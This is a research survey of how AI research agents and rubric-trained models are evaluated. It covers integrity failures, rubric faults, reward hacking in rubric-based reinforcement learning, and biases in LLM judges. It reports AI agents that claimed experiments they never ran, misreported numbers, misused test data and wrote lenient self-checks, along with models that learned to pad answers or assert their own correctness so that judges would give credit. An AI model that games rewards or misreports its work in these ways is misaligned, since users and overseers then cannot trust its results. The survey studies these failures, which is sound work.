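Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, some for more than one reason. In 90 of them the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Less common problems included misuse of test data (23 submissions) and misreported baseline results (15).

*Into the Unknown* describes the 114 submissions as not honest, which is too strong to apply to every case. A paper can differ from its code simply because the agent changed the code and didn't update the text. Claiming to have run a nonexistent experiment is more serious, whatever the cause. About half of all submissions contained a false claim of completed work.

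The most common reason for failure on the direction rubric was inadequate files or records, which the judge found in 128 submissions. The rubric required records such as a plan timestamped before the experiments and training logs for each repetition. These requirements help a judge check the work, but an agent could meet them without being a good scientist, or neglect them and still find something important. Inadequate records do not explain all of the zeros, because records count toward completeness and every submission also failed sufficiency. The judge also found that 120 submissions did not follow the required methods, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 83 missed the scientist's targets.

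To find out how the agents had gone wrong, the researchers read the logs of 64 submissions chosen at random from an earlier set of 105. In 58 of the 64, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the program's list of runs. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the four missing experiments went unnoticed in later reviews.

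In 34 of the 64, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and moved on without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline in one test but lost when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. In 21 submissions, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier. Extra time alone seems unlikely to fix these problems, since an agent's longer runs passed no more often than its shorter ones.

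### When the judge is also a contestant

*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as its judge, and GPT-6 Astra also came first. An AI judge may favor work by the same model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-most integrity passes, comes from the same company. Favoritism could explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it cannot explain the main result, because GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 of its own papers.

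The researchers compared the judge with human experts. Each scientist commented on three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers split the comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

| Subject of the comments | Number of comments | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
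|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The percentages are averages over papers. If every comment counts equally, coverage of quality and impact falls to 75%, because the rubrics missed a larger share of the comments on papers where the experts commented most.

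The perfect agreement in the first row is encouraging, but it is better evidence that the judge can recognize failure than that it would recognize success. The expert found every paper inadequate, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed just as well. GPT-6 Astra wrote none of the papers in this comparison, so the comparison can't show whether the judge was too generous to its own work.

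A second test measured consistency by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual direction items, giving the same rating every time on 94.9% of them, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results are compatible because a changed item rating affects the overall grade only if it decides whether the submission passes. If a submission has already failed ten items, a different rating on an eleventh doesn't change the grade. Some of GPT-6 Astra's apparent consistency may therefore come from how many submissions it failed.

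This test compared each judge with itself, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 would have ranked the agents differently. The simplest check for favoritism would be to have a judge from another company grade all 135 submissions.

### One rubric for any claim

Because the rubrics in *Into the Unknown* are specific to each direction, a scientist has to write a new one for every problem. *TruthInsightBench* instead uses the same 29 items, grouped under six dimensions, for every task and applies them to whatever the agent decides to claim. It draws on 40 studies from 2018 to 2024 in ten scientific fields. The agent receives a neutral goal and the data from one study, but not the study's identity, conclusions or methods.

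| Dimension | Points | Example of what the judge checks | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence auditability | 45 | The agent's analysis reproduces its key numbers | 78–81% |
| Robustness | 15 | The conclusion survives a change of sample or method | 9–14% |
| Control testing | 15 | The method finds nothing in data with no signal | 11–16% |
| Cross-dataset generalization | 10 | The claim holds on new data | Under 1% |
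| Novelty | 10 | The claim adds to the earlier literature | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | The agent states what would overturn the claim | 29–33% |

The judge marks each item as fully met, half met or unmet, which gives every claim a score out of 100. The task score is then

$$R = 0.6\,S_1 + 0.2\,S_2 + B_{\text{yield}} + B_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{false}}$$

with limits of 0 and 100. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores of the agent's best two distinct claims. $B_{\text{yield}}$ adds up to 10 points for having as many as four claims that score at least 40 each, and $B_{\text{target}}$ adds up to 10 for matching the hidden study's findings. $P_{\text{false}}$ subtracts 5 points, up to a total of 10, for each claim that contradicts the agent's own results or a recalculation from the data.

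These weights give a lot of credit for good documentation. Suppose an agent makes four new, perfectly documented claims but never runs a control or tests whether the results are robust. Each claim gets 45 points for auditability and 10 for novelty, for a total of 55. The task score is then 0.8 × 55 + 10, or 54, even if the agent matches none of the hidden findings. The four real agents averaged only a few points more. The breakdown by dimension is more informative than the total because it shows that the agents rarely tried to disprove their own claims.

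In one chemistry task, for example, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. An agent can tell the difference only by trying another method or moving the points slightly. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

Some low scores are due to the benchmark itself. Certain tasks offer no second dataset on which to test a claim, and an agent that works in one continuous session cannot easily prove that it fixed its criteria before seeing the results. The agents all ran on one mid-range model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models may do better. The judge was a compressed version of GLM-5.1, and nobody has yet compared its judgments with those of human experts. Its scores may be too high for auditability (78–81%) or too low for the controls.

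### Eight ways to write a bad rubric

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in rubrics. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, including *ResearchRubrics*, and revised their list of faults until new rubrics added nothing to it. The final list has eight faults. The examples below are based on the paper's, except the one for low signal.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
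|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A term has no objective anchor | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | 10 points if a summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The judge lacks the means to check a fact | 10 points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric scores the wrong goal or is needlessly strict | 5 points for including five academic citations in a haiku |
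| Missing criteria | No item covers a requirement of the task | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric scores only tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Padding is enough for a top score | 5 points for ten advantages and 5 for ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Low signal | Good and bad work score about the same | 5 points for writing in English and 5 for staying on the topic |
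| Redundant | Several items score the same thing | 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being "easy to understand" |

A later version of the list drops low signal and adds miscalibrated weighting, in which points for minor requirements can make up for failing the main one. An example is a rubric for a decision memo that gives five points for the filename and one for the right decision.

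The harm a rubric fault does depends on how the item verdicts are combined. In a weighted score, redundant items count the same quality several times. If every item must pass, stating a requirement twice mostly just gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Bundling several necessary requirements into one item also makes no difference in that case, because the submission has to meet them all anyway. A hackable rubric does the most damage in training, where a model can learn to pad its answers. A strict rule for combining verdicts can produce low signal even when the criteria are good. *Into the Unknown* gave all 135 submissions the same final result, although their item scores varied widely.

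The experts agreed on 87% of the labels. They found that 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the AI-generated ones. Subjective wording affected 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the generated ones. People apparently tend to demand too specific an answer, while models tend to leave too much to the judge's interpretation. But the number of faults in a rubric is only weakly related to whether a judge using it agrees with human preferences. Qi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16, with an average of 3.66 faults where judge and human disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed.

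### An audit of medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) applied the list to three medical benchmarks. Its main case was HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, labeled 65.4% of the criteria misaligned or rigid, 40.7% subjective, 29.6% non-atomic and 23.3% ungrounded. It also judged that 97.7% of the conversations had rubrics missing at least one criterion.

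Those rates depend heavily on the judge. Across five AI judges, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with low-signal rubrics ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The judges agreed poorly on which items had a given fault, averaging between 0.08 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether a response met a criterion. AI judges seem to apply rubrics much more consistently than they criticize them. Labels accepted by a majority of the five judges are safer to use, and a majority still labeled 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 11.3% as non-atomic.

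Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether bundling, one of the faults, changes scores. They split each bundled criterion into parts worth equal points and had the same AI grader score the same responses again. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for recommending at least one of three tests. A response that recommends one test gets 6 points under the original rubric and 2 after the split. If the criterion instead requires all three tests, a response that recommends two gets 0 points under the original rubric and 4 after the split.

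As predicted, splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores and splitting "all of" items raised them. On the conversations that contained such criteria, the drop was 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and the rise was 18.9 points in one test. A grader that had become harsher or more lenient overall would have moved both in the same direction. Over the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle lowered the six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points under two graders and left their ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one of" items are penalties, scores mostly rose.

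Dixit and Hosseini point out that a change in score does not prove that the original criterion was wrong. A physician who writes "at least one of" may mean that any one test is enough, in which case the split rubric penalizes a good answer. But the experiment does show that an absolute score, such as 54% on a medical benchmark, partly reflects how the rubric writers grouped their requirements. This matters more for deciding whether a model is good enough for patients than for deciding which model is best.

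### Can a rubric credit a result that nobody expected?

The high rate of rigid criteria in human-written rubrics suggests that these rubrics may penalize original work. Experts can write their own idea of a good answer into the criteria, as in the FrontierScience problem whose rubric gave a point for one particular chemical process.

Criteria for exploratory directions can be worded neutrally, so a rubric can credit an unexpected answer to a question the expert anticipated. In the quantum algorithm example, suppose the scientist expects the algorithm to fail at 1% noise, but an agent finds that it survives up to 5%. The criterion "shows that the output fails near 1% noise" would penalize this discovery, while "reports the noise level at which the output fails, with results from repeated runs" would accept it.

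Directions that ask for an improvement are harder to word this way. If the task is to find a faster algorithm, a proof that none exists would not meet it, although the proof might be worth more than a small gain in speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's paper on its own unsuccessful method is a less impressive example. The auditors treated it as a failure to keep trying, but a more sympathetic reader could call it an honest negative result. A rubric that gave full credit for negative results would also reward agents for giving up early, unless it required evidence of a thorough search.

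An answer to a different question is even harder to credit. For example, an agent might notice an error in the original paper or find that another quantity explains the data better. In *ResearchRubrics*, as with EurekaBench's insight questions, an insight outside the listed criteria adds nothing to the score.

*TruthInsightBench* can credit such a finding because its items concern the evidence for a claim rather than its content. It scores null results and counterexamples by the same standards as positive findings. But this also makes it a poor measure of importance. Only six of the 100 points depend on whether a claim adds to existing knowledge, so a well-documented but uninteresting new correlation can earn as much as an explanation that changes how scientists see the problem.

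A criterion can cover the right subject and still miss what an expert cares about. In *Into the Unknown*, two rubric items tested whether a follow-up paper on the forces between atoms grounded its method in the literature and engaged with earlier work. The judge gave the paper high marks because it compared its method with several others, but the scientist objected that it summarized previous work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method.

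The researchers suggest turning objections like this into new rubric items. The rubric would then cover more of the qualities its writers had not thought to include, but scores from different dates would be hard to compare unless someone regraded the older submissions. Criteria written in response to a particular paper may also fit that paper too well. Another option is to use the rubric as a filter and have experts judge the merit of whatever passes. The threshold would need to be chosen carefully, because under the strict rule in *Into the Unknown* no submissions would have reached the experts.

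## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

A rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A fault in the rubric that would make a benchmark slightly less accurate can then change how the model writes every answer. In experiments on medical and scientific questions, rubric scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving, and sometimes while they got worse. The approach has worked better for research plans, where experts usually preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's.

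### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge's verdicts on the criteria into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and of each fault it avoids.

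Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 for explaining how to take the temperature and 2 for recommending fluids, with a penalty of 4 for an unsafe drug dose. A response that covers emergency care and fluids and avoids the unsafe dose scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If the model adds a vague paragraph about thermometers and the judge accepts it, the score rises to 1. Ten more paragraphs on other subjects would not lower the score, even if they were wrong, because no criterion covers them.

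Most of the experiments train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes perhaps 8 or 16 responses to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A criterion that every response passes, or every response fails, therefore has no effect. *RuACT* (2026) found that 61% of the criterion checks in one medical training run had no effect for this reason.

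Models often fail a criterion only because the prompt doesn't state it. *RuACT* raised the pass rate on universally failed criteria from 1% to 91% by stating them in the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.25 on medical prompts and 0.30 on scientific ones, but 0.75 and 0.65 when given the rubric. In two training runs where the model wasn't shown the rubric, its scores never exceeded 0.38 and 0.36. Much of what models learn from rubric training seems to be which points an examiner will look for.

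### Credit that other judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 scientific ones. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. The runs in each field differed only in the judge that supplied the reward, called the *training verifier*. This was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older OpenAI model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses but had no influence on training.

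The *exploitation rate* compares saved copies of the model 25 training steps apart. It looks only at criteria that the verifier credits in the later copy but did not credit in the earlier one:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

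| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the total score was undeserved. The rate may also rise partly because the model has already learned the criteria it can honestly meet. With the weak verifier, the panel's score for the medical responses still rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. The verifier's own score kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training.

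The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. Using a larger model didn't help. With the weak verifier, the medical exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in a model with twice as many parameters and in one with more than four times as many.

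The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of responses labeled by medical and scientific experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. So some of the credit counted as exploitation under the strong verifier may have been deserved.

A language model sorted the 53,447 cases of rejected credit into three kinds. One criterion in the data requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, diluting the blood. A verifier could wrongly pass a response in any of these ways:

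| Kind of error | Share of cases | How it could happen with this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The response gives the rise in plasma volume but not the dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The response mentions anemia in pregnancy, and the verifier infers the rest |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The response discusses blood changes in pregnancy in general |

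The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, and the mix of error types was nearly the same. Qi and colleagues list bundled criteria as a fault. Splitting them should reduce the first kind of error, but it wouldn't stop a verifier from reading too much into a response.

A model can also learn to fill its responses with claims that they are correct or meet the requirements, without supplying the content. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run on scientific prompts in which such claims became more common. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of responses. When the researchers regraded the flagged responses with the same judge and told it to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This model had first been trained to imitate answers written to satisfy the rubrics. The score of a model first trained on a teacher's feedback on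 its own attempts fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

### Higher scores for worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. To separate this *rubric-design failure* from verifier failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong verifier, once with the rubrics and once without them. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

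On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness, and they were nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It's fairly easy to list what an answer should contain but impossible to list every way it might mislead. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar pattern within the rubric score, with some components falling as the total rose.

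The judges without rubrics weren't entirely neutral. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models and found that the result depends on the field. In medicine, two AI judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is therefore strong in medicine but unsettled in science.

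### When the honest answer is that nobody can tell

Sometimes the correct finding is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, collected 169 tasks of this kind and had language models write rubrics for them. One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of benefit. A confident answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no figure could be derived scored 36.

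Qin and colleagues tested each rubric by having a capable model read it and write an answer designed to score well. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest one and, according to another model, made claims the evidence didn't support. On 150 tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. The share ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 of the hardest tasks, but they had selected these tasks because at least two of three rubric writers had already failed on them.

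Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Rubrics based on each task's own list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited in 45 attempts, but whoever writes such a rubric already knows that the question has no answer.

The absolute rates are unreliable. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 attacks, and the rate was 33%, 67% or 76% depending on the checker. They also didn't train any models. A model in training doesn't usually see the rubric, but over thousands of attempts it can learn that confident answers score better. An AI system trained this way to do research would learn to draw conclusions from data that don't support any.

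### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in medicine to adding up the scores for separate criteria. In the fever example, an answer that gives only the emergency advice scores 9/14, since it also gets credit for avoiding the unsafe dose. An answer that gives everything except the emergency advice gets the same score. If a model can produce advice about thermometers and fluids more easily than emergency advice, training on these scores gives it no incentive to learn the emergency advice.

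The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides the rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{weight of the groups that the response meets in full}}{\text{weight of all groups}}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, and $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. Suppose one group contains the emergency advice and the unsafe dose, and the other contains the temperature and fluids. The answer with only the emergency advice still gets 9/14, but the one without it drops to 5/14. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the group's credit.

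The researchers measured coverage, which is the share of each case's own HealthBench rubric that a model satisfies, and appropriateness. The second score uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. An AI judge applied both. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model:

| Reward used in medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
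|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so no longer rewarding each criterion separately matters more than the failure clauses. Shorter answers barely helped. In science, training lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2.

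ProRubric's medical answers still scored 17 points lower for appropriateness than the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary, since a model trained to imitate RubricHub's sample responses scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. Imitation lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, though, by 5 points at this size and by 12 for a model twice as large.

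*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) addresses padding more directly. Its reward combines the rubric score, treated as recall (the share of the desired content that a response covers), with precision (the share of the response's sentences that are both correct and necessary). On medical prompts, the model trained with this reward had a 68.0% win rate against the original model, compared with 10.6% for the model trained with the usual reward.

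For original work, this remedy has a serious drawback. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to satisfy the rubric. Suppose a response has ten correct, necessary sentences and a recall of 0.6. With equal weight on precision and recall, it scores

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.6} = 0.75$$

If the model adds two sentences about a true and important discovery that the rubric doesn't mention, precision drops to 10/12 and the score drops to 0.70. Under an ordinary rubric, the discovery would not have changed the score.

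### Moving the target and knowing when to stop

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. For instance, a model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because many rubrics include "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

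They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check quality on other benchmarks. The table gives the Claude scores:

| Field and reward | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

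Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both fields, the model trained on the full rubric scored higher at its best point than the late-stage average with dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than using the unchanged rubric, with a late-stage medical average of 27.0%.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, improved quality in both fields at every model size tested.

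A trainer who wants to stop at the best point needs a way to recognize it. Periodic checks by a stronger judge would work, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable it would find those same responses without the rubric:

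$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

Each log-probability is averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with the rubric. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

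The gap can reveal a misled verifier but not a bad rubric, because it measures progress toward answers written for that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Training on research plans

Most of these results concern written answers to medical or scientific questions, by models much smaller than the leading ones. Research also involves choosing what to test, running experiments and responding to surprises. Training models to write research plans is closer to research, but the models still only produce a document.

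For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues, mainly at Meta, had a language model read papers and extract from each a research goal, rubric criteria and a summary of the solution. A second model picked the best examples and the ten best criteria for each goal. The machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B model graded the research plans written for these goals. It counted a criterion as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. To discourage padding, the researchers subtracted a full point, the most a plan could earn, from any plan longer than 750 words.

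In the final test, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The model's average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Thorough and sound | 72.5% |
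| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

A later version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of research goals. This is better evidence than most of the medical studies offer, because people, not AI judges, compared the plans. But nobody carried out the plans, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left it to human scientists to judge the novelty and value of the goals.

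The weaknesses in clarity and feasibility suggest that the plans had begun to develop the same problem as the medical answers. After about 120 steps, the model's grade from the frozen copy kept rising, but its grade from Claude Sonnet 4 stopped keeping up. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. This check requires a better judge than the model being trained, and the developer of the best available model wouldn't have one.

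The experts considered 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan, but some criteria seem to describe the published solution rather than the requirements of the problem. One goal, for example, was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric required a trial-and-error method modeled on how people learn to use tools, and a stopping rule that compared successive versions of the instructions. A plan with a different method that worked equally well could lose both points.

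Other criteria in the same rubric, such as requiring the system to be fully automated, repeated the stated goal. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PaperGym* that a reader could infer 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set from the question alone, so a model can earn credit by paraphrasing the question. They reduced the figure to 3.7% in their own data by drawing the question from a paper's aims and background and most of the rubric from its methods and experiments. In three-way comparisons, an AI judge preferred plans from a small model trained on this data 58.1% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained on RubricHub's science data and 13.7% for the untrained model.

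No human experts judged those plans, and the change may reduce originality. Restating the question scores lower under the new rubrics, but the criteria depend more on how the original scientists solved the problem, so a model gains more by guessing their method than by finding a better one.

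## Language models as judges of quality and novelty

Language models produced most of the rubric scores described so far, and in several studies other language models checked those scores. These judges do fairly well when given written criteria. But when they judge which of two research ideas is more novel, one sentence in their instructions can reverse many of their verdicts.

### Forms of model judge

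A *pointwise* judge scores one response at a time, for example from 1 to 5. A *pairwise* judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Choosing is often easier than scoring, but it doesn't show whether either response is good. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten responses.

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging their scores, taking a majority vote or requiring them all to agree. Suppose three judges each make a mistake in 20% of cases. The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

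An *agentic* judge gathers evidence before it decides. It might search the literature, read an agent's logs or run the submitted code. This takes more time and compute, and the judge can also misread what it finds.

### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. This can flatter a useless judge. If a person calls 90% of papers "not novel", a judge that says "not novel" every time will agree with that person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

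$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, but in the example both shares are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. The correction explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the lower figure probably also reflects how badly the judges recognize answers of equal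 quality.

A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. The judges' MT-Bench scores were close together, so small differences moved them several places. Still, a judge that agrees with people about which chatbot answers are better may be poor at finding errors.

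### Position, length, leniency and self-preference

Many pairwise judges favor a response because of its position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, showed them each pair in both orders. On overall quality, the judges picked whichever response came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. The bias varies greatly between models. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model, one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, so repeating the same comparison would not have revealed the bias.

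The usual countermeasure to position bias, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, is to run the judge on the responses in both orders and average the results. If the judge picks the first response both times, the average is a tie. Averaging removes the bias from the score, but in this case it doesn't identify the better response.

The evidence on whether judges favor longer responses is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. But *PRIMEAPE* found that when people rated two responses as tied and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Both results can be right, because a weak preference for length matters most when the responses are otherwise equal. Evaluators can adjust scores statistically for length or write penalties for padding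 into the rubric, but either remedy may also penalize a response that is longer because it contains more.

In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied leniency, the tendency to score too high. They used a creativity test with six linked steps, from listing the problems in a future scenario to writing an action plan. Model judges that scored the answers directly gave too many high scores. These judges' agreement with human raters was 0.24 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily.

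The researchers then divided the work between two models. One went through the answer step by step and took notes on each quality in the rubric, and the other scored the notes without seeing the answer. Agreement rose to 0.64, and high scores became less common. When the first model took notes on all six steps at once, agreement fell to 0.01, so the method depends on careful notes. The second model also can't give credit for anything the first one left out, which is a risk when scoring original work.

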